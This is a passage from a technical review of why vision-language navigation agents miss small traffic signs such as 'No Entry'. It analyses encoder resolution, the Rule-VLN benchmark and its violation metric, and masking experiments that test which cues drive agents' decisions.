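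*Ground Slow, Move Fast* (Wei, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes DualVLN, one of the four agents that Makowski and colleagues studied, which can also turn or tilt its view in steps of 15 degrees before it picks its next waypoint. It learned to do this because the waypoint may be hidden or outside the frame, and nothing in this training directs it to look for signs. On the paper's robots, the camera points 15 degrees downwards. If such a camera sat half a metre above the floor and had a 60-degree vertical field of view, a door sign at a height of 1.5 m would leave the frame once the robot came within 3.7 m, possibly before the sign was large enough to read.

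### Resizing and patches

Software may shrink the image before the model receives it. In *Know When to Zoom*, Vohra and Xu (2026) measured how online services handle images for seven models from four vendors. Newer Claude models receive at most 2,576 pixels on an image's long side, so a car 20 pixels wide in an 8000 by 6000 photo arrives about 6 pixels wide. OpenAI's default setting does not shrink images but rejects very large ones. A robot's 640 by 480 frame is small enough to arrive at full resolution, but a high-resolution street panorama may not be.

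Vohra and Xu also tested how small the models could read, using random five-character codes printed on grey backgrounds. On the smallest background, 1024 pixels wide, no model needed capitals taller than 6 pixels to read half of the codes, and several needed only about 4. On a background 8000 pixels wide, Claude Sonnet 5.5 needed 12 pixels instead of 4.2, mostly because the image was shrunk. Letters 10 cm tall on the sign in the example would be only 2 pixels tall in the 60-degree image. An agent might still recognise a red disc at that distance, but it could not read the words.

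The encoder then converts the patches into tokens, the units the language model processes. Many models merge neighbouring patches, so one token covers a square 28 or 32 pixels wide. A sign smaller than this shares its token with the wall or sky behind it, and if it lies where four squares meet, it is split between four tokens.

Detail can be lost at this stage even when the pixels contain it. In an example from *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?* (Ge, Li and colleagues, 2026), the model Qwen2.5-VL-7B missed a purple detail in a large photo. Encoding the same region again at the same density did not help, although a person could see the purple in it. The model read the colour correctly when those pixels were enlarged eightfold in each direction. Enlarging adds no information about the scene, but it spreads the detail over more tokens.

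### How accuracy falls with size

Researchers have known since the first widely used VLMs that these models have trouble with small objects. In *Towards Perceiving Small Visual Details in Zero-shot Visual Question Answering* (2023), a model at first fails to recognise a small street sign, but the probability it assigns to the correct answer rises steadily as the image is cropped towards the sign. *Exploring Perceptual Limitation of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) divides two standard question sets into fifths by the size of the relevant object, and every model tested was markedly less accurate on small objects. In *CIVET* (2025), a controlled test, shrinking objects to a quarter of their size lowered accuracy in most cases for every model.

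Size in tokens is more informative than size in pixels. Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026), in *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe*, define $S$ as the number of tokens that an object spans per side:

$$S = \frac{m s}{t}$$

Here $m$ is the object's size in pixels in the original image, $s$ is the factor by which the image is rescaled, and $t$ is the width of a token in pixels. In one test, 12 models were given a picture of a target and asked for the position of every copy in a larger image. Recall, the share of targets that a model found, rose gradually with $S$. The value of $S$ at which a model found half of the targets ranged from below 0.3 to 1.28. A second test, meant to check that tokens were responsible, changed Gemini 3.8's token budget but not the image. The model's recall of 8-pixel targets rose from 0.44 to 0.54 and then to 0.71.

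With tokens 28 pixels wide, the sign in the example has an $S$ of 0.42 in the 60-degree view and 0.14 in the 120-degree view. Gemini 3.8 needed an $S$ of 0.76 to reach 90% recall and precision, while Gemini 4 needed 0.29 with the same number of tokens per image. By this rough comparison, Gemini 4 could find the sign in the narrow view but would probably miss it in the wide one. The test is easier than navigation in one respect, because Shi and colleagues told the models what to look for.

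Clutter can also make targets harder to find. With target size fixed, Qwen3-VL found both targets when there were two, but only 22% when there were 96. The latest models do much better, and GPT-6.1's recall did not drop even with 324.

Results on real photos are less encouraging than those on printed codes. Vohra and Xu asked 601 multiple-choice questions about small objects in large photos. Splitting each photo into up to nine tiles and sending them with an overview raised the accuracy of the Claude and Gemini models by 11.1 to 14.5 percentage points. On the 304 questions where Claude had already received the photo at full size, the tiles still added 12.2 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 5.3 for Sonnet 5.5. Tiles also helped in a question set where the typical target was 36 pixels across, more than twice the width of a 14-pixel patch. A sign can therefore be large enough to recognise and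 still go unnoticed in a full scene, which is why some proposed remedies give the agent magnified crops.

A larger image fixes some errors but not all. *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026) compares versions of Qwen3-VL with 2 to 32 billion parameters on images from 224 to 2048 pixels. Its examples include questions about small details that a larger image helped the models answer, and others that the smaller models got wrong even with a large image.

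### Semantic neglect in the encoder

Training also affects what an encoder represents. In *Prioritized Semantic Learning for Zero-shot Instance Navigation*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that image-goal navigation, a common training task, gives agents little reason to recognise objects. In this task, the agent receives a photo taken somewhere in a building and has to go to that spot. Researchers like the task because it needs no object labels. CLIP, a pretrained model, gives an image and a fitting description similar vectors, so researchers can later make the agent search for objects by replacing the goal photo's vector with the vector for a word such as "chair". An earlier agent called ZSON works this way.

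An agent can find the spot shown in a photo by matching the outlines of walls and furniture, without recognising any of them. To test this strategy, Sun and colleagues trained a layout-only agent, which received images reduced to edges and contours, and a semantic-only agent, which received the view and the goal through two frozen CLIP encoders. ZSON combines a frozen CLIP encoder for the goal with a trainable encoder for the current view. On the image-goal task, the layout-only agent was competitive with ZSON, and the semantic-only agent did worst. Sun and colleagues call the problem "semantic neglect". The goal photos contributed to it, as CLIP classified most of them as "wall" or "room" rather than as one of six common objects.

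Heat maps of the encoders' features suggested the same conclusion. All the agents' trainable encoders responded mainly to contours and edges. The frozen CLIP encoders responded more to objects, mostly those in the centre of the image, whereas roadside signs usually appear away from the centre.

The remedy, called Prioritized Semantic Learning (PSL), has three parts. The agent gets an additional frozen CLIP encoder for its current view, and a small network compares this view with the goal and condenses the result into a shorter vector. The training also changes. At each goal location, the software renders views in many directions and keeps those that CLIP assigns most confidently to a single object category, meaning those with the lowest entropy

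$$-\frac{1}{\ln |C|}\sum_{c \in C} p_c \ln p_c$$

where $C$ is the set of six object categories and $p_c$ is the probability of category $c$. The reward no longer requires the agent to match the vertical tilt of the goal photo, which makes exact outline matching less useful. Finally, at test time, the software replaces the vector for the goal text with a weighted average of about 100,000 stored image vectors, giving the most weight to those closest to the text. This brings the goal closer to what the agent saw in training.

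Sun and colleagues tested the parts on ObjectNav and on a harder task in which the agent must find one specific object from a written description.

| Agent | ObjectNav success | Success at finding one described object |
|---|---|---|
| ZSON | 25.5% | 10.6% |
| With the comparison network | 33.7% | 13.0% |
| With the selected goal views | 30.4% | 11.8% |
| With both | 35.0% | 12.3% |
| With both and the relaxed reward | 42.4% | 16.5% |

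SPL (success weighted by path length) on ObjectNav rose from 12.6% to 19.2%. The agent also beat ZSON by 11.3 points on 15 kinds of object that were not used to choose the goal views. It succeeded more often than ESC, which builds a map and queries GPT-3.5, but ESC took more efficient routes, with an SPL of 22.3%. The remedy depends heavily on the stored images. Without them, the full agent found the described object in only 6.6% of episodes, fewer than ZSON. Sun and colleagues also chose the best saved version of their agent separately for each test task, which tends to inflate the results.

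PSL makes an agent better at noticing what its goal mentions. That may not help with a "No Entry" sign, because the goal doesn't mention the sign. The comparison network learns to keep information that helps match the view to the goal, and nothing in its training teaches it to keep information about a prohibition.

### Memory of earlier frames

An agent may need to remember a sign that has left the frame, for example when the sign stands before the junction it applies to. Keeping every image in full takes a lot of computation, so many agents compress what they have seen. *ScaffoldNav* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds eight tokens per frame to an indoor agent built on a VLM. During training, separate output layers use these tokens to reconstruct the distance to surfaces, the walkable areas and the passages. The agent keeps the tokens for the whole episode but keeps images only within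 a sliding window. With access to all past tokens, it succeeded in 55.3% of episodes, compared with 50.8% when it could use only the current ones. The tokens might also carry traces of a sign, but the added training objectives cover only geometry.

VNT-PA, the navigation planner in *Visual Navigation Transformer with Pose Attention* (Li, Romero and colleagues, 2026), compresses its images further. It works from depth images, which record the distance to each surface and were collected on an earlier trip through the building. It reduces the 256 patches of each image to a single token and discards 79% of the images, keeping only those that show enough space not covered by the images already stored. This suits its purely geometric task, and the planner reaches 93.3% of its goals. If an agent with a colour camera used the same filter, it could discard a closer view of a familiar wall, even if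 that was the first view in which a sign on the wall was legible.

### From features to a move

Even if the features contain the sign, the language model may not use them. *VLMs Need Words* (Shahgir, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that VLMs often fail at fine visual distinctions although their internal representations contain the necessary information. The models did much better when the things they had to compare had names. A standard "No Entry" sign has a name, so this failure should be less common with it than with an improvised marking on the road.

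DualVLN divides the decision between two models. A large VLM picks the farthest visible point on the intended path about twice a second, and a small controller turns that choice into movement 30 times a second. The controller receives four learned vectors from the VLM, plus its own camera images compressed into 32 tokens. Wei and colleagues found that the controller can correct a point placed slightly too close to an obstacle, but not one that is wrong in meaning. If the VLM picks a point beyond a "No Entry" sign, the controller will probably steer around the obstacles and drive there.

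An agent's limited set of moves can also hide its uncertainty. Vohra and Xu let their models answer that an image did not show enough detail. Among the questions that a model got right with tiles but wrong with the whole photo, the Claude and Gemini models answered about half by saying that they could not tell. The two Gemini models gave a confident wrong answer to 43% and 48% of these questions, compared with 5% and 9% for the two Claude models. A typical indoor agent can only move or stop, so it has no way to report that it cannot make out a sign, and it will probably move as if the sign were not there.

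### What attention maps can show

Researchers often use attention maps to illustrate what a navigation agent relies on. An attention layer gives each part of the input a weight, then adds up the parts' vectors in proportion to these weights. The map colours the image by weight. In two frames mapped by Li and colleagues, VNT-PA's weights are highest on the floor in front of a wall corner, on open doorways and at the foot of a staircase. Jiang and colleagues replayed 768 decisions and compared ScaffoldNav with the same model trained without the geometry tokens. ScaffoldNav gave more weight to doors and other passages in 74% of the decisions, and to words about direction and passages in 68%.

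The attention to geometry in these maps is expected from the agents' inputs and training, so it is not evidence that they ignore signs. VNT-PA receives only depth images and the position of its goal, so it cannot read a sign and has to plan from the shape of the building. ScaffoldNav had learned to reconstruct passages, and the 768 decisions came from its training routes, so extra weight on passages is expected. Attention to geometry is also often correct. On a four-legged robot indoors, ScaffoldNav's training raised success from 51.7% to 71.7% on instructions that required judging distances or getting through doorways and partly blocked routes. Even an agent that obeys a "No Entry" sign needs geometry to find an open street to take instead.

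An image region's effect on the decision depends on both its attention weight and the vector being weighted, so a large weight does not mean a large effect. Suppose the road has a weight of 0.9 and its vector adds 1 to the score for going forward, while the sign has a weight of 0.1 and its vector subtracts 20. The road contributes +0.9 and the sign −2, so the agent stops because of the sign, even though the sign barely shows up on the attention map. Earlier layers also mix information between positions, so by the last layer, the vector at a doorway may contain information about a sign next to it. A small sign may even share a patch with the door frame, and a map drawn patch by patch could not separate them.

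A VLM can also attend to the right part of an image and still answer wrongly. *MLLMs Know Where to Look* (2025) compares the attention VLMs pay to the region containing the answer with the attention they pay to other regions of the same size. In most layers, the correct region received more attention than average, even when the model's answer was wrong. An agent could therefore attend to a sign and still fail to read it.

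Changing an input and observing the result gives better evidence. When Jiang and colleagues blocked ScaffoldNav's geometry tokens at test time, success fell from 55.3% to 52.8%. The same model trained without these tokens had reached 48.8%, so less than half of the 6.5-point gain depended on having them available during the test. Another version received exact depth data as an extra input and had a success rate of 44.3%. Replacing the depth data with a meaningless constant lowered success by only half a point, so the model was barely using it.

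## Rule-VLN: a benchmark that forbids passable streets

Rule-VLN separates agents that obey "No Entry" signs from agents that ignore them, which the standard scores cannot do. Wen and colleagues built it by marking some moves in the Touchdown benchmark's street graph as forbidden and using an image generator to add matching signs to the street photographs, where the roads still look open.

### Passable edges and permitted edges

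In Touchdown's graph, each node in the set $V$ is a street panorama, and each edge in the set $E_{\text{geo}}$ connects two neighbouring panoramas. Rule-VLN divides each panorama into slices, one for each viewing direction, and the agent moves by choosing a slice.

Rule-VLN then adds a validity mask $\mathcal{M}$, which gives every move a value of 1 or 0. A move from $v$ to $v'$ gets a 0 if the slice facing $v'$ contains a sign that prohibits the move, and a 1 otherwise. The permitted edges are

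$$E_{\text{sem}} = \{\, e \in E_{\text{geo}} \mid \mathcal{M}(e) = 1 \,\}$$

The agent must reach its goal using only edges in $E_{\text{sem}}$, which it has to identify from the images. At the junction with the "No Entry" sign, the street on the left is in $E_{\text{geo}}$ but not in $E_{\text{sem}}$.

The mask depends on what the agent sees from its current node, so a street can be closed at one end and open at the other, like a real one-way street. Touchdown's undirected graph can't represent this.

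### The collection of signs

The rules come from the dataset CityNav-Rules-73K, which contains 73,937 samples of signs in 177 categories from several regions of the world. The language model GPT-5 labeled each category with which of four moves (straight, left, right and U-turn) remain allowed. A "no right turn" sign, for example, leaves straight, left and U-turn. Software can combine these labels with the layout of the junction to determine which edges a sign closes.

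The samples describe both a sign's appearance, such as "red circle", and its meaning, such as "No Entry". Wen and colleagues wanted agents to learn what the appearance means, for instance that a red circle signals a prohibition and a blue circle an obligation.

A fixed set of moves per category works well for a plain "No Entry" sign, but less well for signs that apply only to lorries or at certain hours, because the right move then depends on who is travelling and when.

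Rule-VLN uses only some of the 177 categories, and about 60% of the rules it places are "action-impacting". The other 40% presumably do not restrict where the agent can go. Comparing the two kinds could show whether an agent that turns away from a prohibition is reacting to its meaning or just to the presence of a sign, but the published scores do not separate them.

### Which nodes get a sign

A sign on a street that no route uses wouldn't test an agent, so Wen and colleagues ranked the nodes by a score with four components. Degree centrality counts a node's connections and is highest at large junctions. Betweenness centrality measures how many shortest paths between other nodes run through the node, which identifies bottlenecks. Path dependence reflects how well traffic could get around the node if it were closed. Path frequency reflects how often routes pass through the node, and Wen and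 colleagues included it to keep agents from succeeding with memorised shortcuts.

They used the score to choose 8,180 nodes and divided them into four levels of difficulty.

| Level | Nodes with signs | Share of instructions affected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,941 | 31.44% |
| 2 | 2,029 | 54.79% |
| 3 | 2,163 | 74.52% |
| 4 | 2,047 | 91.13% |
| All | 8,180 | 99.93% |

The four node counts add up to the total, so each level appears to use its own set of nodes. The number of signs hardly changes from level to level. Higher levels are harder because more of the routes pass their signs.

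### Painting the signs into the photographs

Wen and colleagues add signs with a method they call Mask-Prioritized Semantic Injection (MPSI). The software first crops the panorama and marks which pixels show road. It then retrieves a sign whose allowed moves match those chosen for the node, and uses the road's outline to position the sign. Panoramas bend straight lines, so the software warps the sign's outline to match.

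A diffusion transformer, which generates images by starting from random noise and removing it in steps, then adds the sign. Two masks, one for the shape of the sign and one for the rule on it, keep the model from altering the rest of the street. The model also receives a reference picture of the sign, encoded by CLIP, because image generators that work from text alone often garble symbols and lettering.

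To discard failures, the software uses CLIP to score how well each painted crop matches the name of its rule. Wen and colleagues model the distribution of these scores, $s$, as a mixture of two bell curves:

$$p(s) = \pi_1\,\mathcal{N}(s \mid \mu_1, \sigma_1^2) + \pi_2\,\mathcal{N}(s \mid \mu_2, \sigma_2^2)$$

Each $\pi$ is the weight of a curve, $\mu$ its mean and $\sigma^2$ its variance. The software keeps the images that belong to the higher-scoring curve and blends them back into their panoramas. Because this standard is relative, the filter would still keep the better signs in a batch even if most were hard to read.

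The edited panoramas have an average structural similarity of 0.928 to the originals (1 means identical), compared with 0.752 for FLUX.1-Fill, a general image-editing model. This mainly confirms that the method changes little around the signs. The average CLIP score for the match between sign and rule is also higher, at 16.42 compared with 15.20, but the filter had already removed images with low CLIP scores. Neither score measures how many of the signs a person could read from the road.

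A remedy that shows magnified crops to a vision-language model (VLM) lowered FLAME's violation rate by up to 19.26 percentage points, so at least many of the signs are readable up close. They could still look out of place, because they come from around the world and some may have designs that never appear in New York, where all the streets are.

### Counting violations

Wen and colleagues measure violations with a score of their own, the constraint violation rate (CVR):

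$$\text{CVR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{V_i}{E_i}$$

Here $N$ is the number of episodes, $V_i$ is the number of violations in episode $i$, and $E_i$ is the number of steps in that episode at which a rule was nearby. Dividing by $E_i$ accounts for some agents coming across more signs than others.

Suppose an agent is near a rule for five steps in one episode and breaks it at two of them, then is near a rule for one step in another episode and breaks it there. The episodes have violation rates of 0.40 and 1.00, which average to a CVR of 0.70. Pooling the steps instead gives three violations in six steps, or 0.50. The CVR is higher because the one step in the second episode counts as much as all five in the first.

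The formula is undefined (0/0) for an episode in which the agent never comes near a rule. Such episodes must be either left out or given a value, and the choice can change the score a lot. If an agent breaks a rule at 60% of the steps where one is nearby, but only 40% of its episodes contain such steps, its CVR is 60% when the other episodes are left out and 24% when they count as zero. The choice matters most at Level 1, where about two thirds of the instructions are unaffected.

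An agent can also have a low CVR without reading any signs, because a nearby rule does not always forbid the move the agent was going to make. At a junction with three exits, one forbidden, an agent that chose at random would have a CVR of 33%. An agent that circled next to a sign ten times before passing it would have a CVR of 10%. A CVR of 21% therefore does not mean that the agent obeyed 79% of the signs.

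### How four agents scored

Wen and colleagues tested two specialised agents they class as traditional, ORAR and Loc4plan, and two built on large language models, VELMA and FLAME. VELMA describes its surroundings to the language model in text, so a sign can influence it only if the description mentions the sign. FLAME receives images directly. Each cell gives task completion (TC), then CVR, in per cent.

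| Agent | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORAR | 11.81 / 39.48 | 10.02 / 38.55 | 9.69 / 40.22 | 6.37 / 32.50 |
| Loc4plan | 13.01 / 39.45 | 10.95 / 38.67 | 10.42 / 40.80 | 7.30 / 33.42 |
| VELMA | 14.80 / 29.01 | 13.93 / 33.30 | 12.21 / 31.69 | 9.16 / 23.77 |
| FLAME | 24.36 / 21.17 | 17.90 / 33.68 | 11.43 / 41.79 | 8.95 / 33.89 |

FLAME changes the most. At Level 1 it has the highest TC and the lowest CVR of the four agents. By Level 3 its TC has fallen by more than half and its CVR has almost doubled, making it the highest. At Level 4 it stops farther from the goal on average than any other agent, with a shortest-path distance (SPD) of 26.29, compared with 17.12 at Level 1.

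CVR rises less for the other three agents, by under three points between Levels 1 and 3. One possible reason is how episodes without rules are counted. FLAME is better at staying on the instructed route, so at Level 1 many of its episodes may not come near a sign. If those episodes count as zero, its CVR would start low and climb as signs spread to more routes, even if it reacted to each sign the same way at every level. Agents that often lose their way would encounter signs elsewhere in the city at every level.

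### How often the agents would arrive without signs

To measure how much the signs lower an agent's score, we need its score on the same routes without them. Wen and colleagues plot such a run, which they call Level 0, but do not give its numbers. *FLAME* reports scores for all four agents on Touchdown's original test set, where FLAME completed 40.20% of tasks. But Wen and colleagues widened FLAME's view and retrained it, so the two set-ups differ in more than the signs.

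The four levels themselves allow a rough estimate. Suppose an agent completes a share $b$ of the unaffected routes and a smaller share $a$ of the affected ones. If $f$ is the share of affected routes, then

$$\text{TC} = (1-f)\,b + f\,a$$

Fitting this line by least squares to the four levels gives one estimate of $a$ and $b$ for each agent. Every fitted value is within 1.2 points of the published one.

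| Agent | Published TC on Touchdown | Estimated TC on unaffected routes | Estimated TC on affected routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORAR | 29.6% | 15% | 6% |
| Loc4plan | 32.9% | 16% | 7% |
| VELMA | 27.4% | 18% | 9% |
| FLAME | 40.2% | 32% | 6% |

By this estimate, FLAME would complete about 32% of its tasks without signs. Its fall from Level 1 to Level 4 is then mostly due to the growing share of affected routes, on which it does badly at every level. The estimate assumes that affected routes are equally hard at every level, which may not hold if routes at Level 4 pass several signs.

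For the other agents, the estimates are well below the published scores even on routes without signs. Something else about the set-up must have lowered their scores, possibly the field of view. In *FLAME*, restricting ORAR's view reduced its TC from 29.60% to 21.34%. Subtracting a Level 1 score from a published Touchdown score would therefore exaggerate the effect of the signs.

### Why violations fall at Level 4

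From Level 3 to Level 4, FLAME's CVR falls from 41.79% to 33.89%, although its TC keeps falling. Wen and colleagues do not explain this. The cause is probably where the Level 4 signs stand, rather than FLAME becoming better at obeying them. The CVR of all four agents fell by nearly the same amount, between 7.4 and 7.9 points, and such different agents are unlikely to improve by the same amount.

These signs affect the most routes, so they probably stand at the busiest junctions. Agents would spend more steps near a rule there, and at many of those steps the rule might not apply to the direction they want to take. Large junctions also have more exits. An agent that ignored signs and chose at random would take the one forbidden exit half the time if there were two exits, but only a quarter of the time if there were four.

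CVR and TC can fall together because an agent with a lower violation rate per step can still break a rule on more routes. If an agent breaks a rule at 42% of the steps near one and each route has one such step, 58% of routes stay free of violations. If the rate drops to 34% but each route has three such steps, only $0.66^3$, or 29%, do. The step counts are invented for illustration.

### What happens after a violation

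Wen and colleagues do not specify what the simulator does when an agent chooses a forbidden edge. The meaning of the TC scores depends on this, because an agent that ignored every sign would fare differently under each possible behavior.

| Response to a forbidden move | Result for an agent that ignores every sign |
|---|---|
| The agent moves on as usual | It arrives as often as it would without signs |
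| The episode counts as a failure | It fails whenever it takes a forbidden edge |
| The agent stays where it is | It gets stuck unless it tries another exit |

If the simulator lets the agent move on as usual, the low TC is puzzling. An agent that ignored signs would follow its instructions to the goal, just as it does when there are no signs, so a fall in TC would mean that the signs had changed its moves or that the edits to the images had confused it. If the simulator blocks the move or ends the episode, ignoring signs would lower TC directly.

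The available evidence slightly favors the first possibility. CVR counts the violations in each episode, which suggests that an episode can continue after the first one. When Wen and colleagues gave FLAME a version of their remedy that stops at signs without planning a detour, FLAME's TC at Level 4 fell from 8.95% to 6.53%. The drop could mean that some runs that broke a rule had reached the goal and counted as completed, but false alarms on permitted streets could also explain it.

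### The cost of a detour

Obeying the signs also makes the task harder. Closing an edge on the shortest route leaves only legal routes that are at least as long, and an agent has more chances to go wrong on a longer route. Touchdown routes average 35 steps. If those steps were independent, FLAME's published TC of 40% would imply a success probability of about 97.4% per step. A detour of 20 extra steps would then reduce its TC to 24%, even if it read every sign correctly.

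Real detours can be longer than that. In one example from Wen and colleagues, an agent using their remedy meets the sign at step 4 and returns to the instructed "first left" only at step 33. The instruction describes none of the streets in between, so the agent has to find its way through them without guidance. An agent trained to follow descriptions could fail at this for reasons unrelated to signs.

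TC therefore combines an agent's ability to notice a prohibition with its ability to plan a new route. CVR more directly measures whether an agent obeys signs, but it also depends on how often the agent would have taken the forbidden street without one. Suppose FLAME enters a street 42% of the time when a sign forbids it. If it also enters 42% of the time without the sign, the sign has no effect. If it enters 80% of the time without the sign, the sign prevents nearly half of those entries. Distinguishing these cases requires a matched test that shows the same scene with and without the sign, and the results by level do not include one.

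### Agents that had never learned the rules

Wen and colleagues conclude that existing agents "over-rely on salient geometry and fail to ground small-scale semantic cues". The agents were never taught that a sign should affect their moves, so the paper's name for the behaviour, the "Goal-driven trap", may mislead by suggesting that they weigh the goal against a rule and choose the goal.

FLAME learned to navigate by imitating demonstrations. It first learned to describe street views, then to summarise routes and copy moves. In the last stage, it learned only to reproduce the demonstrated moves on complete routes. Touchdown's demonstrations contain none of the inserted signs. Because the graph ignores one-way streets, some demonstrations may even run the wrong way past real "Do Not Enter" signs, which would teach an agent to pass those signs.

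A driving benchmark shows how much such training can matter. *TrafficSignBench* (2026) covers 34 traffic signs in 29,000 scenarios, many with road layouts taken from real maps. On its overall measure of success under the rules, standard planners score between 2.9% and 9.0%. After fine-tuning on demonstrations by an expert that obeys the signs, one of these planners, PlanT-2, rises from 5.9% to 72.3% and complies with the sign in 96.6% of episodes. The best expert, which has information that ordinary planners lack, scores 80.0%.

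The fine-tuned planner learned to use the signs. When the researchers removed the information about which sign was present, its score fell from 72.8% to 15.4%. With that information, it obeyed the sign but missed its destination in 24.7% of episodes, and violated a sign in only 3.4%. PlanT-2's original score of 5.9% was low in large part because it had not been trained to follow traffic signs.

FLAME may not learn as easily as PlanT-2 did, because driving scenarios differ from Touchdown's photographs and FLAME has to find the sign in an image that its software has cropped and resized. If its CLIP encoder takes images 224 pixels wide, as common versions of CLIP do, a 0.6 m sign 10 m away would span about 4 pixels in the 120-degree view. Many signs may be too small for FLAME to recognise until it is very close.

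Rule-VLN's scores are compatible with all three explanations for passing a sign. FLAME may not have seen the sign, may not have connected it with the street, or may have recognised the prohibition and continued. The term "Goal-driven trap" fits the agents' behaviour, but the benchmark does not establish that a drive towards the goal causes it.

### Comparison with physical obstacles

Other benchmarks also force agents off the instructed route, but mostly with obstacles. Wen and colleagues compare their benchmark with four constrained benchmarks. Each of the four has fewer than ten categories of rules, and Safe-VLN has only one, collision.

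The closest indoor counterpart is R2R-UNO, which *Navigating Beyond Instructions* (2024) creates by closing up to three redundant edges on each route in the Room-to-Room benchmark. Objects inserted into the images show the obstructions. A filter removes poor insertions, and each object must appear consistently in up to eight neighbouring views. The changes affect 98.8% of Room-to-Room routes, and the average route gets longer as more edges are blocked.

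In R2R-UNO, as in Rule-VLN, the instruction describes a route the agent can no longer take. *Navigating Beyond Instructions* points out that an agent that has left the described route finds it hard to match its surroundings to the text. But each of R2R-UNO's three sets has a training split as well as an evaluation split, so an agent can practise finding detours before the test. Its obstacles also physically block the route, so an agent can respond correctly using geometric cues alone.

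This suggests a control for Rule-VLN in which researchers close the same streets with visible barriers instead of signs and run the same agents again. An agent that failed just as often at the barriers would have trouble with detours in general. If it went around the barriers but continued past the signs, the need to take a detour would not explain its failure.

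## Tests that show which cue drives a decision

Rule-VLN measures how often agents break a rule, but not how often a sign changes what they do. To find out whether a cue affects a decision, researchers have to change the cue, keep everything else the same and compare the agent's behaviour. Several groups have done this with words, objects in the images and whole components of a navigation system. None of them used prohibiting signs, but a test for signs can borrow most of its parts from their work.

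### Hiding words and objects

Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2021), in *Diagnosing Vision-and-Language Navigation*, tested nine trained agents on instructions with some words hidden. In one condition they hid every noun, so "Go left down the hallway toward the exit sign" lost the words "hallway", "exit" and "sign". Hiding any word makes an instruction harder to follow, so they also hid an equal number of randomly chosen words as a control. An agent relies on nouns in particular only if hiding them hurts its performance more than hiding random words does. They repeated the procedure with six direction words: "left", "right", "back", "front", "forward" and "stop".

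Four of the agents ran on Room-to-Room (R2R) and two on Room-across-Room (RxR), which has longer instructions and less direct routes. Three ran on Touchdown's streets. The table shows each agent's success rate, or task completion on Touchdown, with the full instruction. The other columns show the relative change in that rate, so −50% means that it halved.

| Agent | Full instruction | Nouns hidden | Control for nouns | Direction words hidden | Control for direction words |
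|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnvDrop (R2R) | 49.8% | −36% | −31% | −23% | −11% |
| FAST (R2R) | 63.9% | −38% | −26% | −23% | −12% |
| Recurrent VLN-BERT (R2R) | 53.3% | −21% | −8% | −15% | −4% |
| PREVALENT (R2R) | 57.1% | −20% | −8% | −11% | −3% |
| CLIP-ViL (RxR) | 40.2% | −48% | −35% | −39% | −14% |
| HAMT (RxR) | 52.5% | −32% | −23% | −28% | −9% |
| RCONCAT (Touchdown) | 11.8% | −34% | −44% | −73% | −22% |
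| ARC (Touchdown) | 15.2% | −36% | −55% | −90% | −23% |
| VLN-Transformer (Touchdown) | 16.1% | −6% | −15% | −45% | −8% |

All six indoor agents performed worse when nouns were missing from the instructions than when random words were missing. This counts against the theory that navigation agents follow only the layout. It does not show that they recognise furniture or signs, though, because some of the nouns, such as "hallway" and "door", describe the layout.

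On Touchdown, hiding the nouns did less damage than the control, which hid random words instead. Zhu and colleagues conclude that street agents understand objects poorly, and suggest that ResNet-18, the small network that encodes their images, is too weak for city scenes. The comparison is hard to interpret, though, because the control also hid some direction words, which street agents depend on heavily, and may have done more damage for that reason. In the paper's example, the randomly hidden words include "left" and "stop". A Touchdown instruction has about 93 words, including about 16 nouns and six direction words, so hiding 16 random words removes about one direction word per instruction. Two of the three street agents still completed about a third fewer tasks without the nouns, so they probably made some use of them.

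Zhu and colleagues also hid objects in the indoor images by filling the box around each object with the average colour of its surroundings. Hiding all visible objects, about 35 per panorama, cut success by 30% to 67%. This left only walls, floors and ceilings visible, so it must have removed much of the visible layout too. Hiding only the objects mentioned in the instruction lowered success by 5% to 24%, just two to five percentage points more than hiding the same number of random objects. Zhu and colleagues therefore doubt that the agents reliably connect the word "table" with the table in the image. The difference could also be small because an agent recognised the right room from the other things in it.

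Masking a cue may not reveal that an agent can use it if another cue carries the same information. *Which way is 'right'?* (Hahn, Raj and Rehg, 2023) compares two kinds of indoor agent. A sequential agent, like those described so far, chooses one move at a time. A path-ranking agent receives up to 30 complete routes and picks the one that best fits the instruction. The researchers hid words in the instructions and, in one condition, swapped "left" and "right" throughout. The table shows success rates in unseen buildings.

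| Instruction | VLN-BERT (path-ranking) | AirBert (path-ranking) | Recurrent VLN-BERT (sequential) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.90% | 66.45% | 62.75% |
| Nouns hidden | 43.68% | 49.94% | 43.93% |
| "Left" and "right" hidden | 55.56% | 65.82% | 54.66% |
| "Left" and "right" swapped | 56.07% | 66.03% | 46.70% |

Swapping "left" and "right" lowered the sequential agent's score by 16 points but barely changed the path-ranking agents' scores. Hahn and colleagues explain that a path-ranking agent sees each route to its end and can match the nouns to the landmarks along it. If only one candidate passes a piano, the agent can choose it from the word "piano" without using the direction words. These agents did not need "left" on these routes, but they might still use it if two candidates passed identical landmarks on opposite sides. After VLN-BERT was also trained to tell ordered routes from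 shuffled ones and fill in missing direction words, the swap did lower its score, by 3.19 points.

If a "No Entry" sign stands beside a closed barrier, an agent that turns away could be responding to either one. A useful test therefore needs a street where the sign is the only cue that entry is prohibited.

### Measuring a single decision

A small change in how often an agent moves correctly can cause a large change in its success rate on long routes, even if it depends on the words just as much as on short ones. Suppose that hiding some words lowers the chance of a correct move from 97% to 95%, and that a single mistake makes the agent fail the route. On a six-step indoor route, success falls from 83% to 74%, a relative loss of 12%. On a 35-step street route, it falls from 34% to 17%, a relative loss of 52%.

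Yang, Majumdar and Lee (2023), in *Behavioral Analysis of Vision-and-Language Navigation Agents*, raise this objection to masking studies and avoid the problem by measuring a single move. They used RxR because its recordings show which words belong to which point on a route. They cut each route short, kept the words up to that point and added one sentence, such as "Walk towards the chair". The software moved the agent along the shortened route, regardless of which moves the agent would have selected, and then recorded the probability the agent gave to each possible next move. A second run used the same images and route but left out the added sentence, so any difference in the probabilities was an effect of that sentence.

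To test how agents respond to objects, Yang and colleagues built 839 cases. In each, the named object was visible and within 3 m, one exit led within 15 degrees of it, and there was at least one other exit. They left out doors, windows and similar fixtures because it is often unclear which one the instruction refers to. Most of their analysis concerns HAMT, one of the strongest agents of its time.

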